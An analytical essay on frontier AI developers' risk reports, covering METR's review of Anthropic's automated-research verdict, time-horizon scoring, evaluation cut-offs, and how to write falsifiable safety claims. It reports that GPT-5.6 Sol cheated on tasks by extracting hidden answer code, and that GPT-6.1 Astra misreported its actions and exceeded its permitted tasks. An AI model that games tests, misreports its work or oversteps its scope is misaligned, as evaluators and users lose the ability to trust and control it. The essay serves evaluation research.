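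Anthropic could still have reached "very low" by arguing that *b* and *c* were tiny. It didn't estimate either. It also wrote that impacts on this scale were "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly everything researchers do. METR recommended adding an answer option such as "<1% chance", or letting staff enter any percentage.

The sixteen answers also weren't unanimous at first, so the reassuring result depended on follow-up conversations. Five people had chosen something other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. If each of the five had originally meant a chance of at least 50%, the average for all sixteen would have been at least about 16% (5 × 50% ÷ 16), even if the other eleven had thought it impossible.

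Checking whether people understood a question is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only those whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone whose misunderstanding led them to imply less. METR also worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

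One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one didn't answer the question.

METR also doubted the way Anthropic ran the survey, because two things could have nudged staff towards low answers. Anthropic told them that their answers would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and the main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. This suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff were a weak basis for a claim about a rare catastrophe, though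 it doesn't suggest that they underestimated Opus 4.6, since the programmers overestimated AI's help.

### Speeding up research without fully automating it

METR also objected that full automation of AI research was the wrong thing for Anthropic to rule out, because a model could greatly speed up progress without it. For example, the model might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people decided what to study.

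If AI cuts the time for a share *f* of the work to almost nothing and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The pace doubles when *f* is 50%. At 90%, research is ten times as fast, but people still do a tenth of the work, so "AI cannot fully automate research" is still true. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments need computing time that a faster programmer can't shorten. Still, the formula shows why a model could be dangerous even if it falls well short of full automation.

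Anthropic's description of the hazard includes both full automation and dramatic acceleration, but its February argument dealt almost entirely with full automation. Its main evidence about acceleration was a set of graphs of its models' progress, which it described as early-stage work. Its best estimate, held with "low confidence", was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. The survey's median answer was a 100% productivity gain, which would have met the February threshold under the reading that Anthropic ruled out in April.

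METR therefore agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but marked itself "uncertain" on whether this was enough to call the risk low.

### A conclusion that needed outside evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In its summary of the original review, METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" if it had to rely solely on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, months after the release, there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 having automated any key field.

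This outside evidence is reasonable, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic published its verdict. A developer can't wait for months of public use before it decides whether to release a model. An absence of public reports is also better evidence of what outside users can do than of what happens in research inside AI companies, since the companies often keep that research secret. Anthropic may have been right about the risk in February, but its published argument didn't give readers enough reason to believe it.

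METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report by making clear that one person hadn't directly answered the main question and by describing the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", as the survey had. Omitting "modest" had made the result sound stronger, because a model that falls short with modest improvements might succeed with large ones. METR took both problems off its list in an updated review, but advised readers to use the original review. The corrections make the report more accurate but don't fix larger problems, such as the survey's lowest answer having an upper limit of 50%.

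### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is more objective. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. To estimate it, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

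In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
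| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can produce very different results depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes the cheating attempts (3 out of 6), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

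Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with research it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

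METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research.

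So METR's conclusion depended mainly on a comparison with other models. This is fairly good evidence that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a superhuman researcher or a fivefold speed-up, because a model that met it would probably stand out from the others. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's High threshold, which METR didn't mention in its conclusion. If the best existing models were already close to High, another model of about the same ability could be on either side of it.

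### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it gave different grounds from those it gave in February. It wrote that it had seen no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its AI progress, and that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". It had given the same two reasons for Claude Mythos 5, whose research abilities it considered comparable.

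The doubling criterion is a big improvement on "dramatically accelerate", because it has a number and covers the partial automation that METR had said was missing. But two people who agree on every test score could still disagree on whether a model meets it, because they have to judge how much of any speed-up is due to AI. Suppose progress is 2.4 times as fast as before. If extra computing power explains a factor of 1.5, AI explains the remaining factor of 1.6, and the model is below the threshold. If computing power explains a factor of only 1.1, AI explains about 2.2, and the model is above it.

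Anthropic tracks its models' progress with an index that combines scores from many tests. According to thezvi's description of the company's August Risk Report, Mythos was several months ahead of the trend, but Anthropic believed that AI hadn't caused the jump. That may be correct. An outsider can check that Mythos was ahead of the trend, but would need to know a lot about how Anthropic built it to check whether AI caused the jump.

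The choice of baseline also matters. According to SiliconANGLE, the threshold is a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". If AI research is getting harder, the pace without AI's help might have fallen to 0.6 times the old rate. A model that doubled this pace would bring it to 1.2 times the old rate, far below the threshold, even though half of all progress would depend on AI. Using the old rate as the baseline wouldn't be a mistake if the danger comes from the speed itself, but readers could infer little from "no doubling" about how much of the work AI was doing.

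The threshold also has no minimum duration for a "sustained" increase. Waiting prevents a developer from mistaking one unusually good model for a trend, but it also delays the warning. Suppose the pace of AI progress reaches twice its old rate and then doubles every three months. If a company waits six months before calling the increase sustained, progress will already be eight times as fast as it was originally. In August Anthropic described the threshold as a potential early warning, according to thezvi. Anthropic's most acute scenario was a year of AI progress equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. In that scenario, an early warning is useful only if the company can recognise it quickly.

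The substitution claim had also changed since February, when Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher. In August it claimed only that its models couldn't fully substitute for its "entire set" of research scientists and engineers, which thezvi calls a high bar. A model that could replace 90 of 100 researchers would still be below it. Anthropic is entitled to use the harder standard, since it is closer to the danger the company describes, but a reader comparing the two verdicts might not notice that Anthropic's models could have become much more capable without changing the answer.

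Anthropic offered new evidence in August. It interviewed people in other fields, which partly answered METR's objection about using AI research as a proxy, although its estimate for robotics (a 10% speed-up) came from one person. It also introduced CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the company's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%.

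These scores support the claim better than the February survey did because Anthropic stated a mark and the scores are clearly below it. The gap may not last long. Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would take a model past 85%. The test also leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so scores on the full set would probably be higher. According to Axios, Anthropic says it sees signs that AI is speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In February, Anthropic's verdict was still "very low" when Opus 4.6 passed the 0.6 mark. CoBench could help readers check the next such claim, as long as Anthropic keeps the 85% mark and treats a higher score as a reason to change its verdict.

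## Could any test result count against these claims?

The most serious charge against the conclusions of risk reports is that almost any test result could support them. The argument has four steps:

1. A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. A claim without a hazard, a context or a cut-off doesn't indicate which results are likely if it is true.
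3. Developers choose the cut-off after they have seen the results.
4. Developers can therefore present almost any result as support.

### How much a result supports a claim

The first step follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. For any result *R*,

odds after *R* = odds before *R* × P(*R* if the claim is true) / P(*R* if the claim is false)

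The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The result supports the claim if this ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

Suppose the share of beginners who could complete a dangerous task with a model's help is 5%, 25% or 50%, and each is equally likely. A developer gives the task to 20 beginners and five succeed. This result would be strong evidence against the precise claim that the share is 5%. Five successes have a 0.2% chance if the share is 5%, and an average chance of 10.9% across the other two shares. The likelihood ratio is about 1/48, so the probability of the claim falls from 33% to 1%.

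If the developer had claimed only that the model gives "limited" help, the effect of the same five successes would depend on what "limited" means. If "limited" includes a share of 25%, five successes have a 10.2% chance when the claim is true and a 1.5% chance when it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 7, so the successes support the claim.

| Successes out of 20 | Probability of the claim if "limited" means 5% | If it means 5% or 25% | If it covers all three |
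|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 93% | 100% |
| 12 | Nearly 0% | 0.6% | 100% |

The claim has no likelihood ratio until the developer picks a column, which is the second step of the argument. A developer that waits for the results can pick the column that best fits those results. The middle column shows that a modest claim doesn't have to be vague. It allows for a lot of help, but 12 successes would still nearly refute it.

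The second step is too strong when results are extreme, because one success out of 20 supports the claim whatever "limited" means. In 2025 Google DeepMind said its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities without giving cut-offs. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises the missing cut-offs but accepts that the scores were low enough to suggest the claim was right. Missing cut-offs matter more as models improve and their scores move into the disputed range.

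Bayes' rule implies that if a low score makes a claim of safety more likely, a high score must make it less likely. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and 99% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones would pass a test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.2%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 22%, so the developer should be about twice as worried, even though the model is still probably harmless.

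Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 says, correctly, that passing a test designed to rule out an ability doesn't show that the model has it. It adds that even a test designed to show that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't automatically settle whether it has, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on all the evidence. The same passage in the Claude 4 card, published six months earlier, contains neither statement. Under the later wording, no high score is enough to establish that a model has a dangerous ability, although a low score can be enough to rule one out.

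### Cut-offs that a dangerous model could miss

Fixing a cut-off in advance and sticking to it doesn't help if a dangerous model would probably score below it too, because the likelihood ratio for such a score is then close to 1.

Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models on 33 questions about biological weapons. It set the threshold at matching or beating people with relevant PhDs on at least 27. Both models beat them on 17, which Anthropic called "well below the threshold of concern". But a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them about half the time, on 16 or 17 questions. Ignoring ties, its chance of reaching 27 would be about 1 in 6,000. Missing the cut-off was therefore almost no evidence that the models knew less than an expert, and the score suggests they knew about as much.

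AI Lab Watch calls this threshold absurd, along with those for Anthropic's weapons-planning trial. In that trial, Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if people with Claude scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group, and significantly greater if they scored at least five times as high. The control group averaged 25%, so an average of 70% would have reached the lower threshold, but even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group, so no result could have reached the upper one. Anthropic had worked out the thresholds for a trial of real-world success, where the starting rate might be much lower, and then reused them for written plans.

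A developer can also change a result by changing how it counts successes, even if the cut-off stays the same. A model that succeeds in 15% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 80% of the time. It would therefore miss a 50% cut-off if scored on single attempts, but pass if scored on whether any of ten attempts succeeds. AI Lab Watch reports that Google DeepMind first gave its model about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then raised the score to about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts. Anthropic had once planned to give models ten attempts at each task, because somebody could probably improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. It later gave them one attempt on AI research tasks.

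When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch doesn't think the model was dangerous either. Meta's conclusion was right, but the low score didn't support it.

### LAB-Bench before and after Claude 4

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Anthropic used four parts of it: interpreting figures, finding errors in laboratory procedures, working with DNA sequences and planning how to clone genes. A model would reach Anthropic's threshold if it did at least as well as people on all four.

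In February 2025 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that LAB-Bench was saturated and that the company would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". Three months later Anthropic included the test in its Claude 4 system card, with the same threshold and no such warning. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three parts but did much worse than people on figures. Sonnet 4 was "nearing the human baseline". Neither model reached the threshold, which requires matching people on all four parts.

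Elsewhere in the Claude 4 card, Anthropic warned that a METR programming test was saturated and could no longer rule out an ability, and that a set of virology questions was saturated too. The Opus 4.5 card again reports LAB-Bench without such a warning, although Anthropic found that the model beat people on everything except figures.

The omission, which AI Lab Watch noticed, probably didn't change a verdict. Opus 4 received stricter safeguards anyway, and for Sonnet 4 Anthropic also had experts' findings and a trial with human participants. But somebody who read only the Claude 4 card would have counted LAB-Bench as further evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe. It wasn't very good evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, LAB-Bench wasn't designed to measure dangerous abilities, and its section on laboratory procedures asks models to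 spot errors that the designers added to published procedures. Epoch AI also found that models quickly saturated most public multiple-choice tests in this field.

Anthropic didn't change the cut-off but stopped telling readers that the test was no longer valid, which isn't quite what the third step of the argument alleges.

Anthropic also published two cut-offs for its long virology tasks. A score below 50% would rule out the dangerous ability, a score above 80% would indicate it, and anything in between would require more testing. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, Anthropic said the result couldn't settle the question. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on another, also in the middle, but this time Anthropic wrote only that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is true, but the model was also above the rule-out threshold, which shows how a developer with two cut-offs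 can cite the one that makes the result look better.

### The dispute over the "yellow line"

An earlier dispute was about whether Anthropic had quietly weakened a published cut-off. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It defined these signs as a 50% success rate on tasks in an appendix. The appendix gave five tasks but described them as placeholders.

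In Anthropic's May 2024 report on its Claude 3 models, 50% on those five tasks was only a "yellow line". Beyond that score, the company can no longer rule out that a model has reached the "red line", the level of ability that requires stricter safeguards. One reader wrote in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* that the yellow-line tests sounded like the tests Anthropic had previously described for the red line, and guessed that the yellow line might be a safety margin.

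A critic accused Anthropic of turning a limit into a warning without amending its policy. An Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology had changed. Another commentator compared the two documents and found that the policy had defined the limit by a type of task, one that takes an expert two to eight hours, rather than by the five examples. On that reading, Anthropic hadn't clearly changed anything. In October 2024 the critic withdrew the accusation, and Anthropic acknowledged that the old policy was ambiguous.

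So this case doesn't show that Anthropic moved the cut-off. But the commentator who defended Anthropic also thought the yellow line was badly designed, because a warning should come before the limit and the five tasks seemed as hard as the ones that defined the limit. Five tasks are also very few, so a model that could do 60% of such tasks would have a 32% chance of passing no more than two. Anthropic did leave some margin by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts.

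Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, so the dispute had no practical effect. If it had scored 60%, one reading of the policy would have required stricter safeguards, while the other would have required only a closer look. That October, Anthropic replaced the limit with a description of what a model would have to do, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The new definition describes the danger better, but it drops the only number that could be compared with a test result.

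### Cut-offs that Anthropic kept

The third step of the argument is wrong about several of Anthropic's cut-offs, which stayed the same from one system card to the next:

| Cut-off | Later result | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons plans up to 2.8 times as good as the control group's are an acceptable risk | Opus 4: 2.53 times | Could not rule out the danger |
| The same | Sonnet 4: 1.70 times | Below the threshold |
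| More than half of a set of hard programming problems | Opus 4: 40%; Opus 4.5: 47% | Below the cut-off |
| 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks | Opus 4.5: 0.604 | Could not automate an entry-level researcher's job |

The first row is the best evidence against the charge. Anthropic had published the 2.8 limit three months before it released Opus 4, and the model's result was under that limit. Anthropic could have called the risk acceptable by its own standard, but it decided the result was too close to the limit and gave the model stricter safeguards.

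Even here, the limit stayed at 2.8 while the measurement changed. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made plans about 2.1 times as good. By May, under an updated marking scheme from Deloitte, the figure for the same model was 1.53. If the new scheme lowered Opus 4's result in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 under the old scheme, well over the limit. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the scheme for this reason, and it didn't use the lower figure to clear Opus 4. But an outsider who knew only the limit would have missed the change.

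The last row of the table shows what happened when a model crossed a cut-off. The online primer *Claude 4* describes 0.6 as a mark Anthropic had committed to in advance, when Opus 4 scored 0.355. Six months later, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and crossed the cut-offs for most of a second set of research tasks. Anthropic changed neither the 0.6 mark nor its verdict, which now relied partly on a survey of 18 staff. It pointed out that the tests cover short, well-defined tasks, while a junior researcher has to work with other people for weeks.

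That reasoning is sound, but it means that 0.6 was the score at which the test would stop being useful. It was never a defeat condition, which is a result, named in advance, that would make the developer withdraw its claim.

Anthropic also made its verdict on the threshold less important. Crossing the threshold would have required it to argue that the model was unlikely to do harm by pursuing goals of its own. It promised to publish such an argument for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which would spare it "difficult calls about edge cases". For that safeguard, readers no longer had to trust Anthropic's judgement about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

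Opus 4.5 came even closer to a cut-off in a trial that asked experts to work out how to reconstruct a virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score more than twice the control group's would be an important signal. The experts with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, and one more percentage point would have put them over the cut-off. In the same passage, Anthropic called the cut-off "highly conservative" and said it might update it. That may be justified, since even a much better plan could still contain a fatal mistake, but it is better to argue that a cut-off is too strict before a model almost crosses it.

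Anthropic has since moved further away from fixed cut-offs. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results have also changed what companies do. They led Anthropic and OpenAI to add biological safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI to give GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyber attacks in 2026. The companies still released those models, but OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026.

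OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when using them could be unsafe. But it was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

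This is strong evidence against the idea that a developer can and will make any result support a release. OpenAI had a more capable product, a launch date and a developer conference the next day, so it had good reason to justify a release if its standards were loose enough to fit any result.

OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is weaker evidence about the wording of risk reports. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI hasn't said where the bar was or whether it had set the bar before the tests. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original news report didn't name. If the scores had been a little better, OpenAI could have released the model and said it met the bar, and nobody outside the company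 could have checked.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Dangerous knowledge of viruses doesn't make the product worse for customers in the same way, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a bad result in biology.

### Swapping the results

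Suppose an outsider is given the conclusion of a risk report and two sets of test results, the real one and a copy with the high and low scores swapped. If she can tell from the conclusion which set is real, the conclusion depends on the results. Otherwise, the company could have written the same conclusion for either set.

Ten failures in ten attempts would contradict AISI's conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. It is harder to tell what result would contradict OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at hacking puzzles. A reader who saw only that statement would probably not guess that the score was 70%.

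Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, that neither could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4 scored 0.355. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and crossed most of the cut-offs on a set of research tasks, and half the staff in a survey said it had at least doubled their productivity. The verdict is compatible with both sets of results, so a reader who saw only the verdict couldn't tell them apart. The surrounding text would help, because Anthropic warns in the Opus 4.5 card that ruling out the threshold is becoming harder.

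Some results could still have counted against the verdict on Opus 4.5. If 12 of the 18 staff had said that the model could replace a junior colleague, Anthropic could hardly have published the same sentence. But by November 2025, the opinion of the company's own employees had become more likely to change the verdict than a test score.

### Irrefutable, undisclosed and weakly supported claims

An outsider may be unable to match test results to a company's conclusion because no result could refute the conclusion, or because the company hasn't told her which results would. A claim that she can match to results may still have little evidence behind it. Only claims that no result could refute are unfalsifiable, though critics often use the word for all three kinds.

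| Claim | Main problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026: cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Irrefutable by later tests | It describes what OpenAI knew at the time |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro does not "consistently or completely" help people past key stages | Almost irrefutable | Occasional failures are enough to keep it true |
| OpenAI, February 2026: GPT-5.2-Codex is below High for cyber attacks | Undisclosed conditions | OpenAI set minimum scores but didn't print them |
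| OpenAI, September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the bar | Undisclosed conditions | OpenAI hasn't published the bar |
| Anthropic, 2025: Sonnet 4 is below the threshold for known weapons | Weak support, some undisclosed conditions | The trial was small and used an early version of the model |
| Anthropic, February 2026: very low risk from automated research | Weak support | It relied mainly on a staff survey |

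The charge that no test result could count against these claims therefore applies fully to only a few of them. Anthropic changed even "very low", which has no number attached, to "low" when it discovered problems it hadn't known about.

Undisclosed conditions are better than none, because they can restrain the people who know them. Anthropic keeps some of its biological and chemical thresholds secret because it considers them sensitive, but it shares its complete assessment with outside testers. Those testers can notice if a threshold changes, although the public has to rely on them to object. OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company had some standard, since it would otherwise have had little reason to cancel.

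Weak support is a more ordinary problem. Anthropic's claim about automated research would be false if a model started doing the work, so it was refutable. Its support was weak because it relied mainly on the staff survey, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. Better tests could fix that without rewording the claim. OpenAI could make its verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex much easier to check by publishing the minimum scores. But more testing or disclosure would not turn "cannot rule out" into a claim about what Astra can do. To make such a claim, OpenAI had to write a different sentence, as it did three weeks later.

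## Writing a claim that can fail, and the reasons given for not doing so

Almost no trial could refute the claim "The model gives no significant uplift in biological weapons development." A developer can make it refutable with ten additions. The numbers in the new claim are illustrative, and the task stays abstract.

### Ten additions to one sentence

The developer first specifies the class of harm, an attack with a known biological agent that could kill more than 1,000 people. It now needs evidence that its tests are relevant to such agents. If the model greatly helped someone make one, that would count against the claim, but help with a novel agent would not. Most of the additions narrow the claim like this, so the developer will need other claims to cover what this one leaves out.

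The next detail to add to the claim is the actor. The STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin et al.) gives a sample threat model in which a small group has about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. If the developer uses a similar description for people working alone, it has to recruit participants who fit it. Large gains would refute the claim if the participants were science graduates, but not if they were virologists.

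The developer chooses an archived set of websites and no AI tools as the baseline, so it needs a control group that uses only those websites. A large gap between the groups would refute the claim even if a competitor's chatbot would have helped just as much.

Nobody can run a trial in which people make a weapon, so the developer needs a proxy task such as Project P, a harmless laboratory project that requires similar skills. The developer also needs an argument that connects Project P to the real task, and this argument is often weak in published reports. Epoch AI found that benchmarks (question-and-answer tests that a computer marks) were the only biological tests whose results readers could clearly interpret. For other tests, developers gave too little information to show what the measured performance corresponded to. A trial can refute the claim about Project P, and biologists can weaken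 the connecting argument by finding a hard step in the real task that Project P lacks.

A margin then replaces the word "significant". The developer claims that the model raises the share of people who complete Project P by less than six percentage points. If about 6% succeed without the model, the trial needs about 194 people per group. Suppose 12 of the 194 people in the control group succeed. At the 5% level, the other group's result can then mean three things:

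| Successes with the model, out of 194 | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | The gain is less than six points |
| 16 to 33 | The trial doesn't settle the question, so the claim lacks support |
| 34 or more | The gain is more than six points, so the claim is false |

Under the original wording, the developer could have reported "no statistically significant uplift" with as many as 23 successes, nearly twice the control group's 12.

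The developer specifies the elicitation by listing the tools, training and computing budget that participants get with the model. It also has to record what it tried and show how results change with a larger budget. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which one model's score rises from 47.3% to 63.7% with better tools, higher limits and five attempts. If other testers find a gain of more than six points under the listed conditions, the claim is false. If they find such a gain only with better tools than those listed, the claim is true but too narrow to be reassuring.

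The developer also states that the model's biological safeguards are off. It therefore has to test a version that doesn't refuse requests, and it can't dismiss a large gain by saying that its filters would have blocked the questions. It should test the public version too, because removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

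The claim covers six months from release. People find new ways to use a model during that time, and another invented example in STREAM forecasts a 1.3-fold improvement within three to four months. The developer therefore needs a forecast and a plan for repeating the trial. A gain of eight points in the fifth month would refute the claim. By the seventh month the claim would have expired, and the developer would have to renew it or stop relying on it.

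The developer then states its confidence in the claim, 90%. This figure has to account for more than the trial's margin of error, because the participants may have been unusual or the testers may have made a mistake. The developer therefore has to list such doubts and estimate how serious they are. One false claim wouldn't show that 90% was too high. But if the developer made 20 independent claims with 90% confidence and six turned out to be false, it would almost certainly have been overconfident, since there would be only about a 1% chance of six or more failures if each claim really had a 90% chance of being true.

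Finally, the developer writes down the results that would defeat its claim and gives a dated copy to an outside body before testing. STREAM lists five sample conditions, including a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices and a majority of an expert panel calling for stricter safeguards. The developer raises its risk rating only if the model meets three of them, so a trial could show a gain of 80 points without changing the rating. Meeting one condition should be enough to defeat a claim about uplift.

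The finished claim might look like this:

> For six months after its release, Model M with its biological safeguards off will raise the share of people who complete Project P by less than six percentage points, compared with people who have the archived websites in Annex A and no AI. This applies to people working alone with up to $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, using the tools and budget in Annex B. Project P is a harmless stand-in for making a known biological agent that could kill more than 1,000 people. We are 90% confident in this. We will withdraw the claim within 14 days if the combined results of all trials under these conditions do not rule out a six-point gain, or if three of our five outside biologists judge that Project P is not a fair stand-in.

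The last condition still depends on judgement, but readers know whose judgement it is and how many people have to agree. The developer could keep "no significant uplift" in its summary if it defined the phrase this way.

### What the finished claim leaves out

The claim could be true of a dangerous model. It doesn't cover novel agents, chemical weapons, trained biologists or state programmes, and it would still be true if the model halved the time people needed. It also allows a gain of five points, which could be too much if many people tried.

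A small gain on Project P doesn't guarantee a small gain on the real task either. If Project P were so easy that 95% of people completed it without help, no model could add six percentage points. An upper limit on the success rate with the model is more useful. With 15 successes out of 194, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 12%. If everybody who could make the weapon could also complete Project P, then no more than about 12% of people like those tested could make the weapon with the model's help, whatever the success rate without it.

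### Details that could help an attacker

Developers can reasonably object that describing how a model helps with weapons could help someone build one. But of the ten additions, only the proxy task and the elicitation methods are likely to be dangerous to publish. An attacker learns nothing useful from the margin or the confidence level. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body.

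Outsiders have already read unpublished material from Anthropic. Anthropic removed text from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) when it thought the text would increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It showed METR everything it had removed and asked whether the removals were appropriate. SecureBio has since reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports with access to unpublished data. SecureBio withholds dangerous details from its own public reports, but it doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether anything it removed materially affects its conclusions.

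This arrangement works less well when the public text doesn't show that something is missing. METR found no marked redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February section on automated research, although the section relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### An immature science

Anthropic gave the state of the science as one of its reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds proved ambiguous, and because Anthropic was itself uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to act.

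*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, calls this situation the "grey zone". A developer in this zone can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. The author worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". That line would have had to come early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough that a campaign for global action had a realistic chance.

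This is a good argument against relying on one pass-or-fail threshold, but not against precise claims. A developer in the grey zone could say it expects a gain of 0 to 20 percentage points, and a trial showing a gain of 35 would prove it wrong. A wide range also shows readers how little the developer knows. Axios reported that Anthropic became less confident in one of its assessments in August. A published range could have shown readers how much its confidence had fallen.

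### Cut-offs that become targets

The author mainly objects to rigid commitments, and worries about "goodharting", in which staff who think a rule is unreasonable follow its wording but neglect its purpose. Rules that burden a company heavily and add little safety may also turn people against safety work in general.

The author cites Anthropic's stricter security standard as an example of mixed results. The standard led to a concerted effort to protect the company's models from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But the author worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have made it more secure overall. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop sophisticated insiders, a disagreement that more precise wording would have prevented.

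The next level of safeguards created worse incentives, because a company has an obvious reason to avoid a verdict that would force it to pause development. Many people understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect sufficiently capable models from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would become that capable within two years. The author saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause, perhaps for years, or something with a similar effect, and felt that the company's risk assessments were under "distortive pressures".

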